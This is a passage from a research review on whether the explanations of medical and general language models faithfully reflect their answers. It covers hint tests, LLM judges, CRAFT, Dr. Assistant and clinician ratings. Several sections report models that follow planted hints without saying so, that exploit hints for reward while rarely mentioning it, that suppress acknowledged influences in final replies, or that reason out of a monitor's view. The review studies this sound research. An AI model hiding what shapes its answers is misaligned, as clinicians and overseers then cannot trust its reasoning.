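*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore et al., 2026) compared the answers of four small vision-language models with the reasons they gave. One task was to assign a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammogram findings, where 0 means the patient needs more imaging and 1 means a normal result. Each model gave a category, a confidence score for every option and a one-sentence explanation. A rule-based program then determined which category the explanation supported.

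For every model, the answer was wrong but the explanation pointed to the right category in under 5% of cases. Both were wrong in 56% of cases for MedGemma-4B, 83% for Lingshu-7B, 89% for InternVL3-8B and 92% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Nam and colleagues describe these as cases of agreement, but their definition includes cases where the answer and explanation are wrong in different ways, such as an answer of 3 with an explanation that supports 1 when the truth is 0. The percentages therefore don't measure how often answers and explanations matched.

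A model can score higher on accuracy even when its explanation contradicts its answer. For one mammogram, the correct category was 0, but InternVL and MedGemma both described a normal breast, which is category 1. InternVL still answered 0 and was marked correct, while MedGemma gave the answer that followed from its description, 1, and was marked wrong.

There was little evidence that any of the models were reading the images. The best model was right 42.4% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common BI-RADS category would have been right 59.4% of the time on this dataset. Shuffling the options and adding a few fillers changed between 40 and 99% of the answers, depending on the model and task. Larger models might do better, but the results from these four show that an answer and an explanation can be consistent even when neither has much to do with the patient.

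### How far to trust an LLM judge

Kimi-K2.6 labelled about 9,000 to 11,000 steps for each version of Qwen3-8B, far more than doctors would have time for. The usual way to validate such a judge is to compare its labels with people's. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and a doctor each call 90% of explanations consistent, they will agree on 82% by chance. Actual agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

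Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies. Raw agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 66 to 96% in the 13 studies they compared, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies. These figures are respectable but depend on the choice of human standard. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found the same dependence outside medicine. One judge's scores for summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' scores and at 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers' scores.

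Agreement also depends on which errors the test contains. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, which fell to 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. The lower figure matters more for consistency, because the judge's purpose is to catch small but important errors.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested this directly by planting clinical errors in 416 records of AI agents' work and giving the records to six judges. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct records as faulty. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the results overall and lowered the detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning made the wrong value seem justified. Together, the judges and a rule-based checker that had the full patient record caught 97% of the errors.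 The judge in the Reason2Decide-C experiments had neither the note nor such a checker, so it could not have detected that "the pain is mild" was false.

Model judges may also favor their own output. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 favored its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively (−0.2) with those of clinical specialists. The same risk applies to Qwen-3-8B, which graded triage reasons modelled on ones it had written. Its scores also varied between papers, from at most 4.43 for Reason2Decide's consistency in the original to at least 4.74 in the later one. This difference is larger than any improvement it measured.

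The human judgments used as a standard also vary. In the distillation audit, agreement between the two experts had a kappa of 0.56. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), scores for reasoning from a jury of language models correlated more strongly with expert panels' scores (0.66) than a second human panel's scores did (0.31), though the second panel scored only 30 cases and the jury 300.

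Judges are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions than for measuring either model's error rate. Kimi-K2.6 flagged half of the distilled model's steps and the experts flagged just over a third, but all three found a clear increase in flagged steps. Two smaller judges found an increase of about 8 points, but they left more than half of the steps unlabeled, and the increase nearly disappears if all the unlabeled steps were correct.

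A high consistency score shows that a reader, often the model itself, can infer the answer from the explanation. The second explanation of the earache would get full marks even though it supports sending a patient with severe pain home. A low score is more informative. If two steps contradict each other, at least one is false, and if a reason supports a different recommendation from the one given, either the reason or the recommendation needs correcting. A nurse could use an LLM judge to find such cases for review, provided that the judge has access to the patient's note and someone has first tested it on planted errors, but the judge's approval would not justify skipping the review.

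## Trained reasoning compared with retrofitted chain-of-thought

The results of faithfulness tests depend a good deal on how a model learned to write its reasoning.

### Where the reasoning comes from

People can retrofit chain-of-thought in three ways:

- They can add a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to a question for an ordinary language model, which then writes some reasoning before its answer.
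- They can ask for reasons after the answer, as Hong and Roth did.
- They can show the model the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Hasan and colleagues obtained reference rationales for triage this way, and Su and colleagues did the same for dementia.

A model with trained reasoning writes many reasoning traces during training and receives a score for each. For most systems known as reasoning models, the score depends almost entirely on the final answer, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. In a smaller number of experiments, the score also depends on the quality of the reasoning, as in Shao and colleagues' grading of proofs, or on its faithfulness.

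Ordinary models have had some training on their reasoning too. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, point out that developers usually train these models with a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like a reply. The reward model scores the whole reply, including any chain-of-thought, so an ordinary model that thinks step by step on request has learned to write reasoning that appeals to readers but does not necessarily lead to right answers.

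### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features swayed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. The version that Chua and Evans used has four steps:

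1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have an LLM judge decide whether the reasoning describes the hint's influence.

Suppose a triage model recommends seeing a doctor within four hours for an earache, but switches to home care when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favors home care. If the model's reasoning trace gives only reasons why ear pain can wait, it is unfaithful because it omits the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

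Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with seven ordinary ones on general-knowledge questions. The table shows the percentage of switched answers for which the reasoning described the hint's influence.

| Hint | QwQ-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the option, as in earlier examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
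| A long argument for the option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base as DeepSeek-R1, described the professor's influence only 7% of the time. When the hint was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model scored close to zero.

Reasoning models often write two to five times as much as ordinary ones, so they might mention hints only because they write more. To guard against this, Chua and Evans told the judge not to count a mere mention of the hint. They also measured how often the reasoning described an influence that had not occurred. The reasoning models still did better than the ordinary ones.

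The absolute figures are less certain because models sometimes change their answers at random. This affected 1 to 5% of answers, while hints typically changed 10 to 30%. If a hint appears to change 10% of answers but 2 percentage points of that are random, even a perfectly faithful model would score only 80%.

Chua and Evans suggest that rewarding right answers makes reasoning more faithful because a model weighs a consideration better when it writes it down. A reward model, by contrast, cannot detect that a hint changed the answer, and may score a mention of the hint as a mistake. To test this, they had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, only one of which described the hint's influence. Excluding ties, GPT-4o rated the response that left it out higher in 63 to 71% of pairs, depending on which model wrote the responses. Always choosing the shorter response selected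 the one that left it out even more often, in 69 to 82% of pairs.

This evidence is indirect because Chua and Evans could not obtain the reward models and used GPT-4o in their place. If they are right, though, scoring reasoning on how well it reads could make it less faithful. Asking ordinary models to include all relevant factors did not help much. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces helped more. It then described the professor's influence 48% of the time, up from almost never, but the black square's only 9% of the time.

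*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Young reports that in its experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. More reinforcement learning on final answers brought a modest improvement that then leveled off. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Rewarding right answers may therefore encourage a model to write down considerations that help it solve a problem, but it gives the model no reason to mention a shortcut.

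Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. The hints changed 10,276 answers. A Claude model judged whether the traces acknowledged the hint, and the rate ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

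The choice of judge mattered a great deal. A second method searched each trace for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the traces without a match to three LLM judges.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment (%) | Acknowledged, by phrase search and judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
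| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the phrase search counted any mention of it. The 43-point gap for the professor hint therefore probably comes mostly from traces that mention the professor and then argue for his answer on other grounds. The ranking of the hints also changes with the method, since the least acknowledged hint is the model's supposed earlier choice in one column and the metadata in the other.

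Young also concludes that training method and model family predict faithfulness better than size does. Size explained only 7% of the variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. But the 12 models differ in many ways, and no experiment varied only the training method. The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is more informative because the two share a base model.

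A model may acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but not in the reply the user sees. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression. Final replies may also omit most of the reasoning simply to be short, and the experiment did not check how often they repeated other considerations from the trace.

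Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a medical version of the hint test with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA questions. When the hint was wrong, the models followed it 74 to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did so in 51% of cases. Claude's figure includes cases where it rejected the hint, so it isn't directly comparable with the 74 to 85%. A doctor reading one of these explanations would see a medical argument for an option that the model had chosen because the prompt recommended it.

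### Altering the reasoning or the question

Another test is to edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting reasoning traces short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing them. According to Young, the main finding was that the answer's dependence on the written reasoning varied widely between tasks.

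Suppose a triage model reads a nurse's note, recommends a doctor within four hours, and gives this reasoning: "The pain is severe. Ibuprofen has not helped. Severe, unrelieved pain needs a doctor within hours." A tester could delete everything after the first sentence, or change "severe" to "mild", and have the model finish. If it still recommends a doctor within four hours, it did not need the original words. However, the nurse's note is still in the prompt, so the model may have used it to correct the altered word, and the tester could not distinguish this from a recommendation that never depended on the reasoning.

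A trace can also pass this test and fail the hint test, because the written steps can influence the answer and still leave out something else that influences it. If a model invents a medical argument for the professor's answer and then relies on that argument, altering the argument will change the answer, but the trace still doesn't mention the professor.

Afolabi and colleagues altered the question instead. They asked each model for an answer and a chain-of-thought, blacked out the part of the question that one reasoning step referred to, and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Because the question changed, the experiment tests whether the model needed the information it cited, not whether it used the written steps. As with the concepts that Bolla and colleagues removed, a model that used one clue at first may reach the same answer from another when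 the first is removed.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but their own accuracy figures contradict this. ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 2 points, from 92%. The researchers calculated a score of −0.28 for ChatGPT by subtracting the share of wrong answers that were corrected from the share of right answers that were spoiled. But out of every 100 answers, only 8 were originally wrong and 92 were right. The published figures imply that removing steps spoiled about 5% of the right answers and corrected about 33% of the wrong ones, a loss of 4.6 right answers and a gain of 2.6 per 100 questions.

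*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept in a question affects the answer with how much the explanation implies it does. On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored a moderate 0.50 for faithfulness, with large uncertainty (0.18 to 0.77). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both stronger models, scored lower. Clinical test results tended to affect the answers strongly, but their importance as implied by the explanations ranged from low to high.

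### Predicting the model's next answer

Hint tests have a practical weakness: they yield nothing when a model ignores the hint. Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests will become less useful as models get harder to mislead. Their own test, in which observers predict the model's answer to a similar case, doesn't depend on misleading it. They score the benefit of the explanations as

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

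where Acc is the observers' accuracy with and without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. For GPT-5.2, observers were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain of 9.55 points is 34.7% of the 27.5 points that were available.

In this test, models trained to reason had no clear advantage. Gemma 3 4B scored highest of the 18 models, at 36.5%, and the Gemma 3 models were the only ones in the experiment not trained to reason. More reasoning before the answer improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score slightly and made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's. Mayne and colleagues also compared the explanations that Qwen 3 models gave to users with the models' raw reasoning traces. The explanations were more useful for prediction, perhaps because they were shorter, averaging 135 words against 722 for the traces.

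Olmo 3 is a family of models with published versions from every stage of training, which show how the score changed along the way. The score stayed flat or fell while the models learned from general text, then rose during later training, both in the version that learned to reason at length and in the one that did not. The larger reasoning model reached its best score, 34.3%, after the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. Later training in general seems to help, but these results don't show that rewarding correct answers caused the improvement.

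It is less clear how much of the gain comes from faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. For the three strongest models in each family, scores of 30 to 36% fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. About nine-tenths of the gain was therefore available from a model without access to the inner workings of the one being explained. Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' bias towards predicting that answers would change. With explanations, the share of unchanged answers that one observer wrongly predicted would change fell from 35% to 18%.

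The benefit also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes predictions and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, explanations of moral choices made observers' predictions considerably worse.

The hint test and the prediction test measure different abilities, so their results are compatible. Trained reasoning makes a model more likely to mention an unusual influence on its answer, such as a professor's opinion. For ordinary medical or financial features, a short explanation from a model without such training can be just as informative.

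The traces of frontier models may contain less reasoning to test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) finds that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely follows improvements in pretraining.

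### Training on constructed explanations

A reward for right answers affects faithfulness only indirectly. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* describes a more direct approach. For each word $w$ in a text $x$, the researchers measured

$$I(w)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{-w})$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's prediction and $x_{-w}$ is the text with $w$ blacked out. They treated the word with the highest value as the correct explanation and trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such examples. Some versions learned to name the word. Others learned to black it out, or to replace it so that the prediction would change. An explanation counted as faithful if making the corresponding edit did change the prediction.

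The table shows results for the larger model when it learned to name the word. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Faithful explanations before | Faithful explanations after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of posts | 14.0 | 25.5 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
| Natural language inference | 17.7 | 29.9 | 81.4 | 65.3 |
| Topic of news headlines | 18.5 | 28.1 | 81.5 | 59.7 |

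Explanations improved on all three tasks, whereas training on correct labels alone left them about the same or made them worse. Classification accuracy fell by 16 points on inference and 22 on news, although the researchers write that it did not change significantly. The other two explanation styles preserved accuracy on news but lowered it by 11 to 12 points on inference. These losses make the gains in faithfulness harder to interpret because, as with Bolla and colleagues' deletions, a model with less stable predictions can look more faithful.

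A score of 100% was not achievable, because many predictions don't depend on any single word. In a sample of the sentiment examples, the constructed explanations for the larger model passed the test only 30.4% of the time. The trained model's 25.5% is fairly close to that.

Part of the improvement carried over to other kinds of explanation. A model that had learned to name the decisive word also got better at blacking it out and at rewriting the sentence. Gains on new tasks were smaller. After training on sentiment, the share of faithful explanations rose by 7.2 points on inference and 4.4 points on news, but the transfer was reliable only for naming words. Transfer to explanations with several words had the same limit. The study does not cover chain-of-thought. The researchers consider training targets inherently difficult to construct for it, because each step has to influence the later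 steps as well as the answer.

### Rewarding the mention of real influences

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned a hint test into a reward. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. They then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, the word influenced the answer. The model then explains its new answer and receives

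$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the explanation mentions the word and the word changed the answer}\\ 1 & \text{if it does neither}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The inserted word changed the answer in half of the training cases, so a model that always or never mentions it earns a reward only half the time. The test measures the correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. For example, if explanations mention the word in 40 of 50 cases where it changed the answer and in 10 of 50 where it did not, the correlation is 0.6.

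Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models using GRPO. For inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 and 0.404 for Qwen3. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they report 0.664 and 0.607. The paper gives the same two figures for another experiment, so one pair is probably an error. In that experiment, the models learned only to answer yes or no when asked whether a hint had changed their answer. They could often detect an influence but still left it out of their explanations.

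The skill of mentioning influences carried over to new datasets much better than to new kinds of influence. A Llama model trained on inserted words reached a correlation of only 0.178 on users' hints. Training on hints did not help with inserted words, and Qwen3 showed no transfer in either direction. This limits the method's value in medicine, where the most worrying influences are those nobody thought to include in training. For example, a model that has learned to mention a teacher's opinion may still not mention a metal mark on an X-ray.

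Another problem is that Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels from the original model, but training can change which words affect the model's answers. If "secretly" changed the original model's answer but no longer changes the trained model's, the reward still encourages the trained model to mention the word, even though doing so is now unfaithful. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final test used the old labels or new ones. If it used the old ones, a high score could partly mean that the trained model's explanations match the original model's behavior instead of its own.

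Explanations also became shorter, especially when they did not mention the inserted word. Shorter explanations are less likely to include a false mention but may leave out context that a reader needs. The reward includes no score for correct answers, so the training does not use a joint objective. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how the training affected accuracy.

### One reasoning sequence for the answer and the explanation

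Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, changed the structure of the output rather than the reward. Their model first writes a compact reasoning sequence $s$, which may be just a list of numbers. It then generates the answer and the explanation separately:

$$y\sim p(y\mid x,s),\qquad e\sim p(e\mid x,s)$$

The model generates the answer and the explanation separately, with neither conditioned on the other, so the explanation cannot be adjusted to fit the answer. Any agreement between them must come from the input, the reasoning sequence or the shared parameters.

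Researchers trained five language models to imitate simple classifiers. One classifier multiplied eight numbers by fixed weights and checked whether the sum was positive. The explanation set out this calculation, and the reasoning sequence contained the calculation's most important intermediate values. With joint training but no reasoning sequence, Phi-4's answers and explanations agreed in 47% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing. With the sequence, they agreed in 99.5%. For Llama 3 8B, adding the sequence raised agreement from 63% to 96.5%.

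Training on reasoning sequences also improved the answers. Mistral 7B was right 83% of the time when trained on answers alone, 55.5% when trained jointly on answers and explanations, and 100% when the joint training included reasoning sequences. Learning to explain therefore lowered this model's accuracy unless it could use intermediate results for both answering and explaining.

Cahlik and colleagues observed that the models often copied partial decisions from the sequence into their answers and explanations, which suggests that the models used the sequence to produce both. But the researchers could write correct sequences for training only because they had built the classifiers and knew every step. Nobody has such a record of how a nurse arrived at a recommendation. A model could also bypass the sequence, since it can still use the input directly when generating the answer and explanation.

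### Keeping only traces that lead back to the answer

In *CRAFT*, Gajjar and Shah (2026) combine retrofitted and trained reasoning. They wanted small models that could classify mobile-network traffic and justify the result to an operator. A large model, Gemma 4 31B, first receives a set of network measurements with the correct label and writes a reasoning trace. The same model then has to predict the label from only the measurements and the trace. If it succeeds, the example goes into the training set, which is used to teach a small model to write the trace followed by the label.

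On a dataset with four types of traffic, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 83.1% accuracy this way. It reached 35.0% with GRPO and 56.5% with label training followed by GRPO. These comparisons are weak because GRPO ran for 12 hours on a single consumer graphics card with four answers per question. All four alternative methods failed with a smaller model, and three of them left it unable to produce a usable answer after its reasoning.

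A more useful comparison is with a model that doesn't reason at all. The smaller model was 77% accurate when trained to give only a label, compared with 81.0% for CRAFT, a difference of about nine of the roughly 236 test cases. CRAFT's main achievement is therefore to add written reasoning without losing accuracy, which Su and colleagues did not manage for dementia. It is unclear whether the filter explains this result, because Gajjar and Shah did not train a model on unfiltered traces.

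They describe the traces that pass the filter as causally informative, but a useless trace could pass in two ways. First, the large model also sees the measurements and may recognize the traffic without the trace. If it does so 70% of the time, a trace of meaningless text would pass about 70% of the time, as long as it didn't mislead the model. Second, the trace can simply state the label, since its writer knew it. To rule out both, the filter would have to remove the label from the trace and keep only examples that the large model gets wrong without the trace and right with it.

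Even a stricter filter would test how the large model uses the trace, not how the small model does. Hints or alterations could test the small model, but Gajjar and Shah report no such experiments. Traces written to reach a known answer pose another risk in medicine, where Jiang and colleagues found that even a small share of them made a distilled model's steps less accurate.

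## Physicians' ratings of explanations

Physicians can read an explanation and judge whether it is clear, useful and medically sound. They can't judge its faithfulness this way, but researchers can test that with hints and altered inputs. Those tests don't show whether a doctor would find the explanation useful.

The satisfaction results below come from systems whose training objectives did not include coherence. In four of the studies, physicians or medical researchers compared a trained system with another model. *Dr. Assistant* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to suggest what a doctor should ask or tell a patient next. *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (Wang, Vinh and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained to predict whether a patient will have a given disease at the next hospital visit. *Toward Clinically Explainable AI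 for Medical Diagnosis* (Zhu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepMedix-R1, which interprets chest X-rays. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes Deep-DxSearch, which searches guidelines, patient records and medical papers before it suggests a diagnosis.

| System | Raters | Cases | Blinding | Compared with | Result |
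|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Assistant | 11 physicians | 147 rounds of dialogue | Double-blind | GPT-5 | Preferred in 37% of comparisons, against 22% for GPT-5 |
| Model of Wang and colleagues | A professor of medicine and an MD/PhD student | 115 | Blind to the model, but shown the true outcome | The same model before training | Preferred in 94.8 to 98.3% of cases, depending on the criterion |
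| DeepMedix-R1 | 4 chest X-ray physicians | 210 | Not described in the main text | The model it was built from | Preferred in 74% of cases |
| Deep-DxSearch | 3 physicians | 150 | Random order of systems | DeepSeek-R1 | Usefulness 4.5 out of 5, against 3.2 |

### A penalty for leaving the guidelines

Dr. Assistant comes closest to combining a reward for logic with a measure of satisfaction. Guo and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Baidu, had a language model extract diagnostic logic from clinical guidelines and had physicians correct the result. Each of their 11 summaries lists a symptom, the information a doctor should collect and the diseases to consider. A model with 14 billion parameters first learned from 11,000 questions and answers based on these summaries. In reinforcement learning, it then wrote six reasoning steps, such as possible diagnoses and missing information, followed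 by a reply to the patient. With the published weights, the reward appears to be

$$R=0.1\,(s_1+s_2+s_3)+0.3\,(s_4+s_5+s_6)+0.6\,s_7-5n$$

An LLM judge scores each step and the reply ($s_7$) from 0 to 10 for similarity to a reference. It also counts $n$, the number of diagnoses and pieces of information in the response that are missing from the guideline summary. A perfect reply adds 6 points, and each missing item subtracts almost as many.

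The penalty measures agreement with a summary, although Guo and colleagues describe it as a constraint on illogical inference. Suppose the summary for ear pain lists pain severity and middle-ear infection but leaves out disorders of the jaw joint, which can also cause ear pain. A response would lose 5 points for sensibly considering the jaw joint, but would not incur the penalty for contradicting itself by calling the pain severe in one step and mild in another.

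To measure satisfaction, Guo and colleagues took real dialogues between doctors and patients and had Dr. Assistant and one other model each write the next reply. At least two physicians chose the better reply or declared a tie. They rejected irrelevant replies first and then compared medical expertise. About 41% of the comparisons with GPT-5 were ties, and Dr. Assistant led by 15 percentage points. It led HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a much larger medical model, by 27 points. The physicians rated questions and advice for patients, so these results are only indirect evidence about explanations.

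Removing parts of the training gives some idea of what the penalty contributed. The table's second column shows how far each version fell behind the full model in the physicians' choices. The other two columns compare the suggested diagnoses with the true ones, with partial credit for related diseases. Recall is the share of true diagnoses that the model suggested, and precision is the share of its suggestions that were right.

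| Version | Satisfaction (points) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 0.507 | 0.472 |
| Without the guideline penalty | −8.6 | 0.486 | 0.519 |
| Without the reward for reasoning steps | −5.5 | 0.489 | 0.483 |
| Without reinforcement learning | −6.8 | 0.393 | 0.514 |
| Without the questions and answers | −18.8 | 0.502 | 0.448 |

Physicians' satisfaction was 8.6 points lower without the penalty, but that is only about 13 of 147 rounds, and Guo and colleagues report no significance test. The version without the penalty did no better than the version without any reinforcement learning. Diagnostic precision was higher without the penalty, which is puzzling because penalizing unsupported diagnoses should raise it. The penalty may have improved satisfaction in some other way, for example by keeping the replies closer to the questions that guidelines recommend.

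### What the baselines leave open

The highest preference rates come from comparisons with the weakest baseline. Wang and colleagues used a knowledge graph, a database of links between diseases, symptoms, drugs and genes. They gave GPT-4o a patient's diagnosis codes, relevant paths through the graph and the true outcome, and it wrote reasoning as if it had not been given the outcome. They discarded traces that reached the wrong conclusion and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to imitate the rest. This method distills retrofitted chain-of-thought, without a separate training term for coherence.

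The raters then compared the trained model's reasoning with the original Llama's. They preferred the trained model's for clarity and coherence in 111 of 115 cases, for its choice of evidence in 109 and for medical correctness in 113. But the raters also saw the true outcome, which made it easy to mark down reasoning that led to a wrong prediction, and the original Llama's predictions were right only 47% of the time, compared with 85% for the trained model. Llama would have done much better by always answering "no", since Gemma, another untrained model, was right 75% of the time while detecting almost none of the diseases.

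By a rough calculation, a rater who always preferred the model with the right prediction, and tossed a coin when both were right or both wrong, would choose the trained model 69% of the time. This assumes that the models' errors are independent, so that only the trained model is right in 0.85 × 0.53 = 45% of cases, and both are right or both wrong in 48%, half of which go to the trained model. The observed rates are much higher, so the raters probably found the reasoning itself better. They described the original Llama as repetitive, illogical and too quick to predict disease.

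However, the raters' preference may reflect only the benefits of training on GPT-4o's reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained a version without the knowledge graph, but the raters never saw its explanations, so their ratings don't show whether the graph improved the reasoning. The version without the graph was slightly more accurate (86.1% against 85.4%) but worse at ranking patients by risk, with an AUROC of 0.664 against 0.700.

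DeepMedix-R1 raises a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text. They trained it on 351,500 X-ray examples and on 3,900 reasoning traces that GPT-4.1 had written with access to the right answers, then applied GRPO. In 74% of cases, physicians preferred DeepMedix-R1's reasoning overall to that of the original Qwen model, which was prompted to reason before answering. Any of the three training stages could have caused this preference. Even without the two reasoning stages, the trained model wrote X-ray reports that an LLM judge preferred to the original model's in 77% of comparisons.

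The reward may also have favored the features that physicians were asked to look for. It gives most weight to the answer, but it adds 0.05 for each image coordinate the reasoning mentions and subtracts points for coordinates outside the image. The published formula sets a minimum of 0.15 for this part, though the researchers probably meant a maximum. The program doesn't check whether a coordinate marks the right place. In one task, physicians had to choose the reasoning with better fine-grained descriptions of the image, and they chose DeepMedix-R1's in 77% of cases. They took correctness and relevance into account, but frequent references to regions can make reasoning look more careful than it is.

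Zheng and colleagues chose a much stronger baseline, DeepSeek-R1, but it apparently had no access to Deep-DxSearch's medical library. Three physicians with 6 to more than 10 years of experience used each system to diagnose cases and rated both from 1 to 5. They gave Deep-DxSearch 4.2 for transparency and DeepSeek-R1 3.3. The scoring guide requires evidence from verifiable sources for high transparency marks, which puts a model that can't search for sources at a disadvantage, however clearly it reasons.

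DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.0 for time efficiency and Deep-DxSearch scored 2.0. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low score to the time physicians need to read the retrieved evidence. But their scoring guide defines time efficiency by the system's response time, with high marks for under 20 seconds and low marks for over 30. The ratings therefore don't show how much extra reading the explanations required.

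Tests with LLM judges separate the effects of search and training. On rare diseases from an unfamiliar hospital, an untrained model scored 2.87 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts, the same kind of model with search scored 3.50, and Deep-DxSearch scored 3.75. Search alone accounts for about 70% of the improvement. For consistency of reasoning on common diseases from an unfamiliar source, it accounts for about half. If physicians had compared the trained system with an untrained one that could search the same library, their ratings would have been better evidence of the training's effect.

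### Trained, prompted and post-hoc explanations of the same patients

In *TRIAGE*, clinicians rated all three kinds of explanation side by side. The paper's 4-billion-parameter model predicts whether patients in intensive care will die in hospital, and it writes the evidence for survival and for death before giving a probability. The researchers chose this format because ordinary reasoning often ends in a verdict, such as "this patient is likely to die", after which the probability jumps close to 0 or 1. When one large language model reasoned in the ordinary way, its confidence was at least 0.9998 for all 3,228 patients.

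TRIAGE first learns to predict the true outcome and to imitate rationales that a larger model wrote separately for each outcome. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for giving higher risk scores to patients who died than to patients who survived. The first stage uses a joint objective, but the second has no term for explanations.

Two clinicians rated four explanations for each of 30 patients, on scales from 1 to 5. The post-hoc explanation was for STraTS, a neural network that doesn't write explanations. The researchers used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to find the measurements most important to its prediction, and turned these into text. They cut this text to the length of TRIAGE's rationale so that length would not affect the ratings. The last column gives each model's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for predicting death across the dataset, where 100 is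 perfect.

| Explanation | Consistency | Correctness | Helpfulness | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc attributions for STraTS | 3.28 | 3.43 | 2.48 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted to reason | 4.72 | 4.60 | 4.73 | 49.3 |
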